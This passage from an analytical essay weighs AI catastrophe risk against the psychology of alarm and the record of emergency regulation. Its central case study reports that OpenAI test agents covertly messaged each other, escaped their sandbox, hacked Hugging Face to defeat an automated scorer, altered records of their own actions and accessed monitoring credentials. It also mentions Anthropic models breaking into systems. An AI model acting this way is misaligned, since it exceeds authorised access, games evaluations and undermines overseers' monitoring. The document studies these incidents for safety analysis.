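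Years are also a poor measure of how many chances AI systems had to go wrong. The rate of break-ins was one in 47,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first search and one in 120 million in its wider one, but most runs in the wider search probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, ran a test that deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Those actions weren't necessarily as serious as the break-ins, but the comparison shows how much a rate depends on which runs are included in the total.

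### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best-documented AI near miss so far took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many copies of the models as agents, each on its own task and without internet access. The agents found ways to leave one another messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released.

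| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **12 May** | An agent leaves the first message for others during training |
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| **27 June** | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board; they let the test continue |
| **5 July** | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
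| **8 July** | Agents are back online and messaging each other |
| **11–13 July** | The main break-in at Hugging Face |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses an attack without knowing who was behind it |
| **19–20 July** | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| **21 July** | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |

OpenAI asked two outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and the safety laboratory Redwood Research, to investigate. The groups identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).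 The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

The harm was small by comparison. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents obtained "limited private data" from Hugging Face and that the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Booth also describes the immediate consequences as limited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), but adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

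OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into another company. It had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later ran the current version on the records and concluded that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The people who handled the outage on 5 July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI admits in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report, published the same day, uses "could have".

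The first explanation of the agents' behaviour was also wrong, or at least incomplete. In July, reporters wrote that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers but lacked a way to make an automated scorer accept them as honest work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

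### Scoring the incident

A precursor analyst would start by examining the barriers. The models' training should have kept them to their tasks, but it stopped only some agents, which wrote that the activity was unethical and took no part. The isolation failed, the reasoning monitors were off, and staff saw earlier warnings but didn't recognise what they meant. Hugging Face's defences also failed at first, but the company shut the agents out on 13 July.

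Several of these failures were linked. OpenAI had both relaxed its safeguards and left the monitors off because this was an internal test. The agents also shared what they found. After one of them discovered a way into Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours, so the 700 agents were not 700 independent trials. The secrets they could read at OpenAI included credentials for its security monitoring tool, so breaking one barrier gave access to part of another.

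Nobody can turn this into a score like the NRC's. Sattison's conditions for a precursor programme include risk analysis mature enough to identify the possible accidents with confidence, and no such analysis exists for AI. In particular, there is no good estimate of how often agents like these would pick a more dangerous target. But of the two simple cases above, the linked one is clearly the better model of what happened. The harm stayed small partly because the agents were after a test score and the information they wanted was at Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't arranged either as a safeguard.

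How far the incident should move someone's estimate depends on what they knew before it. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that it looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while" internally. Most outsiders had much weaker beliefs beforehand, so they should have moved their estimates further, towards a rate that insiders may already have accepted. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems in testing, with the oldest of Anthropic's cases dating from January. These disclosures raise the count again, though some of the increase came from companies looking harder.

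### Three readings

Many people took the incident as the first real loss of control of an AI system. OpenAI calls it a warning shot and says that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The incident meets RAND's looser definition of loss of control but probably not the stricter one in Bengio and colleagues' report, because OpenAI was able to stop the runs once it understood what was happening.

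Others see **an ordinary security failure**. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes, the software enclosures used for such tests, are "notoriously insecure". OpenAI had let the models connect to a service for downloading software, so the sandbox was never fully sealed. Khlaaf used to audit nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. On this view, OpenAI gave hacking tools to models that were good at using them, left a way out and did not monitor them, and this explains the incident without attributing motives to the models.

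**Humanlike language may also distort the event.** "Rogue", "escape" and "swarm" suggest a group with a will of its own. Some of that language came from the agents, but language models learn from human writing, so they will naturally produce text that sounds like conspirators in a thriller. Fortune (2026) said in July that the models might not have treated what they were doing as cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

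Some of the evidence that would separate these readings already exists:

- **Did the agents register that the target was real?** In Anthropic's four break-ins, the model had been told that it was in a simulation, so a mistaken belief explains a good deal. At least one OpenAI agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and then carried on. That counts against the idea that the models simply didn't know.
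- **Does the behaviour disappear when the safeguards are on?** OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is the best evidence for the security reading, although a hundredth of a common behaviour can still be a lot when thousands of agents are running.
- **Did training encourage it?** A leaky sandbox explains how agents got out but not why they tried. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems increased during one training run, and that some of these attempts earned rewards. This favours the loss-of-control reading.
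- **Does it happen where nothing is leaking?** In the UK test the internet connection was open on purpose, so no sandbox failed, and a different company's model still exceeded its limits in about a fifth of the runs.
- **Does the humanlike text predict what agents do?** So far the answer is mixed. Some agents wrote that they would not take part and then didn't. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems, and went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO".

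Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. If these never said which systems were off limits, the security reading becomes stronger. METR and Redwood covered only 7 to 13 July, so what is known about May and June comes from OpenAI. A more decisive test would run the same model against a mock outside company many times, separately varying the instructions, the monitoring, and whether the agent had an acceptable way to give up on an impossible task.

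On present evidence, Khlaaf is right that the containment was poor, but that only partly explains the incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. The warning about language is mainly useful for deciding what to fear. The agents altered records of their own actions to get past a scorer, which matters for safety whatever one calls it, but isn't evidence of hostility to people.

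The estimate also depends on which explanation of the near miss one accepts. If the cause was one bad sandbox, fixing it lowers the future rate. If training produced the tendency, every copy of the model has it, and barriers at many companies will come under the same kind of pressure. The linked calculation would then apply well beyond OpenAI.

### Why nothing worse has happened

A record without catastrophes is harder to interpret than a near miss because there is no failure to examine. AI developers still have to interpret such a record when they judge whether their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a layered argument about the danger that the company's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. It claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment (aims or habits that conflict with what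 the developers intended) is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

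METR called its review "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but that would be a stronger reason to distrust a flattering review than a critical one. METR also says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed.

METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. Suppose there is a 1% chance that today's models are capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail against a model that was. The risk is then 0.5%. It is also 0.5% if there is a 50% chance that the models are capable enough and a 1% chance that the safeguards would fail. In both cases, there would most likely have been no catastrophe so far. But once models are certainly capable enough, the risk becomes 50% in the first case and 1% in the second.

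METR's view is closer to the first case. If it is right, the quiet years so far provide little evidence about the safeguards, because models that couldn't have caused a catastrophe never tested them. In the Gamma–Poisson formula, those years should add almost nothing to t.

Limited capability is also the one barrier that developers are working to remove. In November METR looked at a different danger, the automation of AI research, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

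## How alarm grows and how it fades

Someone using the Gamma–Poisson formula would raise their estimate of AI risk after each bad event and lower it slightly after each quiet year. Most people's attention is less steady, and they may ignore a danger for years, talk about it constantly for a fortnight and then forget it, while the evidence hardly changes. Most research on why this happens concerns older hazards such as pesticides, toxic waste and tornadoes.

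### How a fear spreads

People who don't know how likely something is tend to judge by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this can feed on itself in a process called an availability cascade. When one person voices a fear, the danger comes to mind more easily for those who hear it, so they find it more plausible and voice it too. Some people join in because they assume others know more than they do. Others join in, or keep quiet about their doubts, because they don't want to seem callous.

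A false alarm can spread even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose a chemical is harmless, and each person has researched it just well enough to have a 60% chance of being right. They announce their opinions one at a time. If the first two call it dangerous, the third should agree even if her own research suggests it is safe, because two findings outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. The first two have a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of both being wrong, and if they are, a thousand people will all share a false belief based on two people's research.

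One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. In early 1989 its manufacturer was halfway through a safety study. Rodents exposed to moderate amounts of Alar had no extra tumours, but high levels of UDMH, a carcinogen that makes up about 1% of Alar, did cause extra tumours. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, extrapolated from these results that Alar would give cancer to about one in every 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Newspapers and talk shows repeated it, Meryl Streep founded a campaign group, and many schools stopped serving apples. Frightened parents called their doctors, and one person asked whether apple juice could be poured down the sink or had to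 go to a toxic waste dump.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had plummeted. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's.

The NRDC had planned for so many outlets to repeat its message that ordinary shoppers couldn't avoid hearing it. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They can work for campaign groups, governments, newspapers or companies, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. Businesses that want limits on lawsuits, for example, publicise the most extravagant damages awards.

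The danger from Alar was disputed. If the NRDC's figure meant roughly 5,000 children with cancer, the EPA's final one would still mean about 80. A United Nations panel thought even this was too high, while two scientists maintained in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the science behind the alarm was solid. Kuran and Sunstein also chose cases in which they thought the danger had turned out to be small, so their article can't show how often cascades are mistaken. Their list of other cascades includes the campaign against smoking, and they report that tobacco kills about 400,000 Americans a year. A cascade explains why many people came to believe something at the same time, but the belief may still be true.

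### When the odds stop mattering

A cascade makes a danger seem more likely than it is. People can also react strongly to a danger while knowing perfectly well that it is unlikely. Sunstein (2002) calls this probability neglect, and his main evidence is an experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Participants imagined that they were due to take part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome. For some this was a $20 penalty, and for others it was a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Each person was given one probability and named the most they would pay to get out of the study. The median answers were:

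| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **$20 penalty** | $1 | $18 |
| **Electric shock** | $7 | $10 |

The risk is 99 times as large in the second column. People offered 18 times as much to avoid the penalty, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock.

This doesn't prove that the people facing the shock ignored the odds. Each person saw only one probability, and a 1% chance of a shock is hard to value without something to compare it with. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) addressed this problem by testing the same people twice. Forty students in Basel first said how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of a side effect, and between pairs of lotteries in which they could lose the sums they had just named. Their choices should have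 matched across the two sets, but they differed 46% of the time. The students picked the option with the better expected value in 61% of the money problems and 49% of the drug problems.

Some of those reversals are noise, since people rarely answer a question the same way every time. But a later experiment tracked what participants looked at and found that they paid less attention to the probabilities when choosing between drugs.

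Other results are weaker. Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, the average offer rose by 173% if he described the cancer plainly and by 81% if he described it in gruesome terms. This fits the expected pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a large project repeated another experiment in Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, which used attractive prizes instead of shocks. The project found a tiny effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation). So strong feelings probably do make people less sensitive to probability, but the ratio from the shock experiment is not a reliable measure of how much.

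Even a moderate version matters for AI policy. In the earlier worked example, a $50 billion halt to development is well worth the money if the risk of catastrophe is 5%, but a waste if it is 0.1%. Human extinction is so frightening that many people may feel about equally afraid at either figure. A government could then infer from their fear that they want something done, but not which measure is worth its cost.

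Sunstein also describes the opposite mistake. People tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe". Many will pay almost nothing to insure against a risk below some threshold, but far more than the insurance is worth against a risk above it. In one study, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying on a single car journey was 0.00000025. This sorting would explain why public concern can jump after a single incident. It also means someone who stops worrying may go straight to treating the risk as zero.

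### Why a near miss can reassure people

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often become less careful after an accident almost happens. In one experiment, students ran a simulated Mars rover and earned payoffs based on their performance. Each day they chose whether to drive or stay put. A severe sandstorm was very likely, and driving through it carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the students also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed.

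*How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article for managers by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reports that three-quarters of the students who knew about the earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups said they knew that the chance of failure was 40%. Surviving a few storms is some evidence that the rover was sturdy and could have justified a little more confidence, but the near misses had instead made the same risk feel more acceptable. Dillon and Tinsley think this happens because people count near misses as successes.

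How people interpret a near miss can change how they respond to later risks. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared two interpretations, using hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling among other hazards. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur took more risks afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

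AI companies usually write the first public account of their own near misses, so they have a lot of influence over whether people see a near miss as a warning or as reassurance. Anthropic's description of its October cases as having "minimal real-world impact" is accurate and reassuring. OpenAI gave both readings when it called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot and stressed that its agents had obtained only limited data. Staff could become complacent in the same way. OpenAI's employees found the agents' message board two weeks before the main break-in and let the test continue. Dillon and Tinsley's results would predict that earlier harmless episodes had made this one look normal, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they did.

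A company can also overuse "it almost failed" by applying it to events that were never going to be disasters, like the false tip in Philadelphia. The barrier-by-barrier analysis that nuclear engineers use is a better guide to how to describe an event.

### Does crying wolf wear people out?

Too many warnings could also cause alarm to fade, though the evidence for this is mixed. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) assumes that they do, warning that false positives "erode credibility" and create pressure to relax standards.

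In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn report a laboratory experiment in which participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. People whose advice had produced more false alarms trusted it less and followed it less often. But making false alarms slightly rarer did not significantly increase trust in the advice or how often people followed it. Telling participants the probability of freezing did more to improve their decisions and to get them to follow the advice.

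About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties across areas with different false-alarm rates. They found 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more expected injuries where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. That is a substantial increase, though most people evidently still took the warnings seriously.

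JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), using four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents' beliefs about how often warnings were wrong were unrelated to their county's actual false-alarm ratio, and that ratio did not predict whether they said they took shelter. The casualty figures are somewhat stronger evidence, because people don't always report accurately what they do in a storm. But if residents don't know their county's ratio, it is unclear how it could make them complacent. Areas with many false alarms may differ from others in some way that the economists didn't measure.

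Unlike tornado warnings, warnings about AI rarely come with a time limit. Everyone knows by evening whether the tornado came. A warning that AI might one day cause a catastrophe can never become a false alarm in this sense, so it can't lose credibility in the same way, or gain any. Amodei's warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet within as little as six months does give a timeframe. If six months pass quietly, many people will count it as a false alarm, even though he said "could". A forecaster who gave a 10% chance would be easier to judge fairly, and the road-salting experiment suggests that people would use the number.

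### Is the alarm of 2026 a panic?

Alarm about AI rose in waves in 2026. In February the founder of an AI company published an essay that got more than 60 million views in two days, as Joe Buccino noted in RealClearWorld. The largest wave came in September, when workers at AI companies warned on social media that the technology might end humanity and newspapers ran articles demanding action. Sharp (2026) wrote in *Some of All Fears* that anxiety about AI was rational but that ten days of this conversation had been "absurd and irresponsible". The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) called for a pause on the panic instead of on AI.

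Lind made the comparison with Covid in a headline, above the warning that "rushed regulation is bad regulation". He argues that there is no "one" AI to be afraid of, or to regulate with a single comprehensive law, because AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. Regulating each use separately is sensible in many cases, since a regulator that understands medical devices is well placed to judge a diagnostic program. It works less well for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were general-purpose systems and the same model could cause trouble in any of those sectors.

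The comparison with Covid is ambiguous. The February essay used it to raise the alarm, saying that AI would be "much bigger" than the pandemic. Covid killed millions of people, so the danger was real, and "Covid panic" must mean that some of the measures did more harm than good. That may be a fair criticism of a particular lockdown or school closure, but it doesn't show that a particular AI rule would do more harm than good too.

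The main reply to Lind is that people became more alarmed because more was going wrong. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, writes that incidents went "from a trickle to a flood". By late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for, and OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. That count partly reflects how hard the companies were looking, and most of the episodes were probably minor. But the break-ins would have happened even if nobody had written about them.

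Kuran and Sunstein separate the two explanations. They call it a cascade when people are frightened by other people's fright, but not when an event leads millions of people to notice a serious risk independently. Both happened in 2026. Anyone can read what the agents did at Hugging Face and become concerned about losing control of such systems. There is no comparable event to examine for extinction, so most people have to rely on what insiders say. Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies, makes a similar distinction in *Big AI to humanity* (2026). He dismisses most disaster scenarios as science fiction but says that AI systems are already hacking their way out of containment. The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

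The value of insiders' testimony depends on how they reached their views. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) argues that insiders mean what they say, contrary to the popular theory that their warnings are marketing. But he thinks their sincerity is no reason to believe them, since nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the same Rationalist community. If he is right about the community, a thousand worried researchers may be closer to the thousand people in the chemical example than to a thousand separate findings. But insiders have seen systems that outsiders haven't, and people with good information of their own are the least likely to follow a cascade. Insiders can strengthen their case by publishing what they have seen, as METR and Redwood did with the Hugging Face records.

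Both sides also accuse each other of having something to gain. Buccino argues that apocalyptic talk helps AI companies resist oversight by suggesting that only they understand the danger. The technology investor Marc Andreessen calls the availability cascade the most important idea he has come across in 20 years (*Availability Cascades*), and strict AI rules would be bad for many technology investors. Motives like these are a good reason to check someone's claims, but they don't show whether a danger exists.

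The volume of argument about AI can also make the public seem more frightened than it is. Parekh cites a *New York Times* poll in which 61% of likely voters opposed building the data centres that power AI. But people also object to data centres because of electricity bills, water use and noise, so the poll doesn't show that 61% fear a catastrophe, let alone that they would support a halt.

The alarm had not rushed Congress into passing laws either. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Ted Lieu proposed requiring a kill switch for AI systems but could not get enough interest. In late September, the chairman of the responsible House committee said that a vote on AI legislation probably wouldn't come until 2027.

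## How rules made in an emergency go wrong, and when they work

Lind warns that "rushed regulation is bad regulation," an argument people made about emergency regulation long before AI. Emergency regulation means binding rules or orders that a government makes under time pressure after an alarming event, with its normal review shortened or skipped, such as the June 2026 order against two AI models. Critics say that lawmakers decide before they know what happened, that campaigners attach old proposals to the new crisis, that the risk moves somewhere else, and that the rules are hard to repeal. The evidence comes mostly from finance, aviation and nuclear power, and it is stronger for some of these complaints than for others.

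### Deciding before the facts are in

In 1921 Congress passed its first law on trading in grain futures, after grain prices had collapsed and farmers blamed speculators. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argues that the farmers were wrong and that prices fell because European farms had returned to the world market after the First World War, creating a surplus of grain. The law did nothing about the surplus, and the farm crisis went on for years.

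A law written in July 2026 could have gone wrong in the same way. If legislators had relied on the first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in, they might have made a rule about keeping test answers secret, although the answers were not the agents' main target.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks this is the usual pattern in American financial law. Her essay *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes how Congress passes laws in a crisis, when little information is available, and fills them with "off-the-rack solutions". She tested part of the idea in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024), using 25 important banking laws from 1927 to 2010. She counted ten as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. Her regression implies that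 the odds of an important banking law passing in a given year were almost four times as high in those periods. The crisis laws also contained more regulation, judging by their wording and complexity, and more regulation followed them.

This is decent evidence that crises produce a lot of regulation, although three crises are a small sample and one had much less effect than the other two. It isn't evidence that the regulation was bad, as Romano acknowledges. A banking system that has just collapsed may well need more rules than a healthy one. Showing that haste led to a mistake requires comparing a particular law with the problem it was meant to solve, as she does with grain.

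Missing facts also matter more for some rules than for others. An official who orders a company to disconnect a leaking test system needs to know only that it is leaking, while someone designing a permanent licensing scheme for AI needs to know much more.

### Old proposals and the Enron scandal

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 as its accounting fraud came to light. The House of Representatives passed a bill the following April, but the Senate did little until a second scandal, at the telecoms company WorldCom, broke that summer. By then only 20% of Americans had much confidence in big business, the lowest figure in more than a decade, and elections were approaching. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. Senator Phil Gramm, who supported it reluctantly, complained that it was "hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy".

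Much of the Act had been proposed before the scandal. In the 1970s Congress considered stopping accounting firms from selling consulting to the companies they audit. Arthur Levitt, who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried and failed to get a full ban in 2000. Reformers had also long wanted audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditors, to consist entirely of independent directors. The campaigners behind the Alar scare had likewise prepared their message in advance.

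Because the ideas were old, researchers had already studied some of them. Romano collected the results:

- **Independent audit committees.** Ten of 16 studies found that making the whole committee independent did not help. Some researchers found that a director with financial expertise was more useful, but the Act required companies only to disclose whether they had one.
- **The consulting ban.** In 19 of 25 studies, the results suggested that there was no problem to solve. Fifteen found no connection between consulting and the quality of audits, one found none at the largest firms, and three found that audits were better.
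- **The ban on loans to executives.** The Senate bill had originally required companies to disclose such loans. Two senators replaced this with a ban, which the Senate adopted without debate. A later study found that most of the loans helped executives buy shares in their own companies, which tends to align their interests with those of shareholders.

Romano's main complaint is that legislators ignored this research even though it was available. Her complaint is well founded for the consulting ban. But counting studies is a rough method, since a study may find no effect simply because it was too small to detect one. The studies also compared companies that had chosen their own arrangements, so they cannot establish causes, as she admits.

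She also left out some of the Act's most important provisions. One created a board to oversee auditors. Another required companies to disclose more about off-balance-sheet deals, which Enron had used to hide much of its debt. Because her evaluation left out the most relevant remedy, it can't show that Congress failed to address the problem. In a reply, *Criticizing the Critics* (Brown, 2006), another law professor conceded that the drafting was uneven but argued that the Act seemed to have improved corporate governance.

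### Ten years later

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The most expensive part of the Act was section 404, which requires most public companies to have an auditor check their internal controls, the procedures that prevent theft and fraud. In the first year, compliance cost Fortune 1000 companies an average of $5.9 million each. Costs fell by 15 to 40% in the second year as companies and auditors learned what to do, and by about another 25% after the new audit board relaxed its requirements in 2007. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the auditor's check.

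Accounting also improved. The proportion of companies whose auditors found their controls inadequate fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. About half of the small firms that audited public companies stopped doing so, and these were generally the worse ones. The number of companies joining the stock market began to fall before the Act passed, though critics had blamed the Act for the decline.

Coates and Srinivasan could not say whether the Act did more good than harm, because Congress had applied it to nearly every large public company at once, leaving no similar companies to compare them with. The best evidence on causes comes from an exemption for companies worth less than $75 million, which at first did not have to comply with section 404. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below that line. He found that in 2004 those just above it paid 86% more for their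 audits and reported their earnings more cautiously. Section 404 therefore had a real cost and probably a benefit for small companies, but his comparison doesn't show its effect on larger ones.

The costs were much easier to measure than the benefits. A company knows what it paid its auditor but not how many frauds the auditor deterred. Coates and Srinivasan think this helps explain why politicians kept attacking the Act after the people who had to comply with it had become less hostile. Even so, only 19% of companies in an SEC survey in 2008 and 2009 said that section 404 had brought them a net benefit in their last completed year. Another 20% said the costs and benefits were about equal.

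The review mostly supports Romano's view of the consulting ban, since later research also found little sign that consulting fees had harmed financial reporting. It doesn't support her title's description of the whole Act as "quack" governance, because a decade of research could not establish that the Act doesn't work.

### When the risk moves elsewhere

People who avoid one danger may expose themselves to another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying and drove instead, which is more dangerous. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) estimated how many of them died as a result. He compared the number of fatal crashes in each of the next 12 months with the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000, adjusted for a slight rise earlier in 2001. He found 1,505 extra fatal crashes. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is 1,595 extra deaths, about six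 times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

The location and timing of the extra driving fit his explanation. Driving increased most on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips, and both the extra driving and the extra crashes disappeared after about a year. But nobody recorded who had switched from flying to driving. Americans drove about 3% more than in the previous year, compared with a normal increase of 0.9%, so the attacks added roughly 2% to the miles driven, yet fatal crashes were about 4% above the baseline. Unless the added trips were unusually dangerous, something else probably caused some of the deaths.

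These deaths also resulted from fear, not from a regulation. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (2007), by Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, is a better source on the effect of a rule. Two months after the attacks, Congress ordered the screening of all checked bags by the end of 2002. Airports introduced screening at different times, so the economists could separate its effect from the general fear of flying. Screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. The economists roughly estimated that the resulting switch to driving caused about 129 deaths in the last three months of 2002.

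The 6% estimate is more reliable than the estimate of 129, which depends on assumptions about how many of the missing passengers drove and how far. If screening prevented the bombing of one full airliner a year, it may have saved about as many lives as were lost to the extra driving, or more, depending on how long that driving lasted. So neither estimate shows that screening was a mistake. But the study does show that a safety rule can cause deaths that aren't counted in the statistics on the danger it addresses.

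Displacement isn't inevitable either. In March 2004 terrorists bombed four commuter trains in Madrid. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but Gigerenzer reports that they did not drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. He suggests this may be because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. Before restricting something, a regulator should find out what people would use instead. With AI, that might be a model with weaker safeguards, or one that anyone can download and modify.

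### Closing reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant to melt down. Over the next 14 months, Japan took all its other reactors out of service, and most stayed shut for years. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised their prices.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates how many people died because they could afford less heating. Electricity prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, by as much as 38% in one region. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities containing 28% of Japan's population. By then, radiation from the accident had killed almost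 nobody, while the evacuation had killed about 1,200 people.

The shutdown should be judged against the expected loss from running the other reactors, not against the accident, which nothing could undo by the time the government had to decide. The chance of another meltdown was hard to estimate in 2011, in an earthquake-prone country whose safety rules had just failed. A pause of some months for inspections could have passed this test, though several years without most of the reactors probably did not. The estimate of the shutdown's harm leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would make the shutdown look worse.

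Germany's response is harder to defend, because its reactors faced no comparable threat from tsunamis. Within days of the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government ordered the oldest ones offline. Parliament then voted to close the rest by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. The phase-out was also an old proposal. An earlier government had agreed to one in 2000, and Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident.

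In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data and machine learning to estimate how each power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The phase-out cost €3 to €8 billion a year, mainly because pollution from the coal killed people. An earlier version of the paper estimated about 1,100 such deaths a year. The economists concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident could think the phase-out worthwhile.

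Their results depend on a model of what would have happened in Germany without the closures, and on how many deaths are attributed to a given amount of pollution. But the direction of the result is hard to dispute, since burning coal causes deaths every year and the closed reactors had been running without a major accident. Of the usual complaints about emergency rules, displaced risk has the strongest evidence. It also applies to rules that weren't rushed, since Germany had 12 years to reconsider and still closed its last reactors.

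### Hard to repeal, or easy to wear down?

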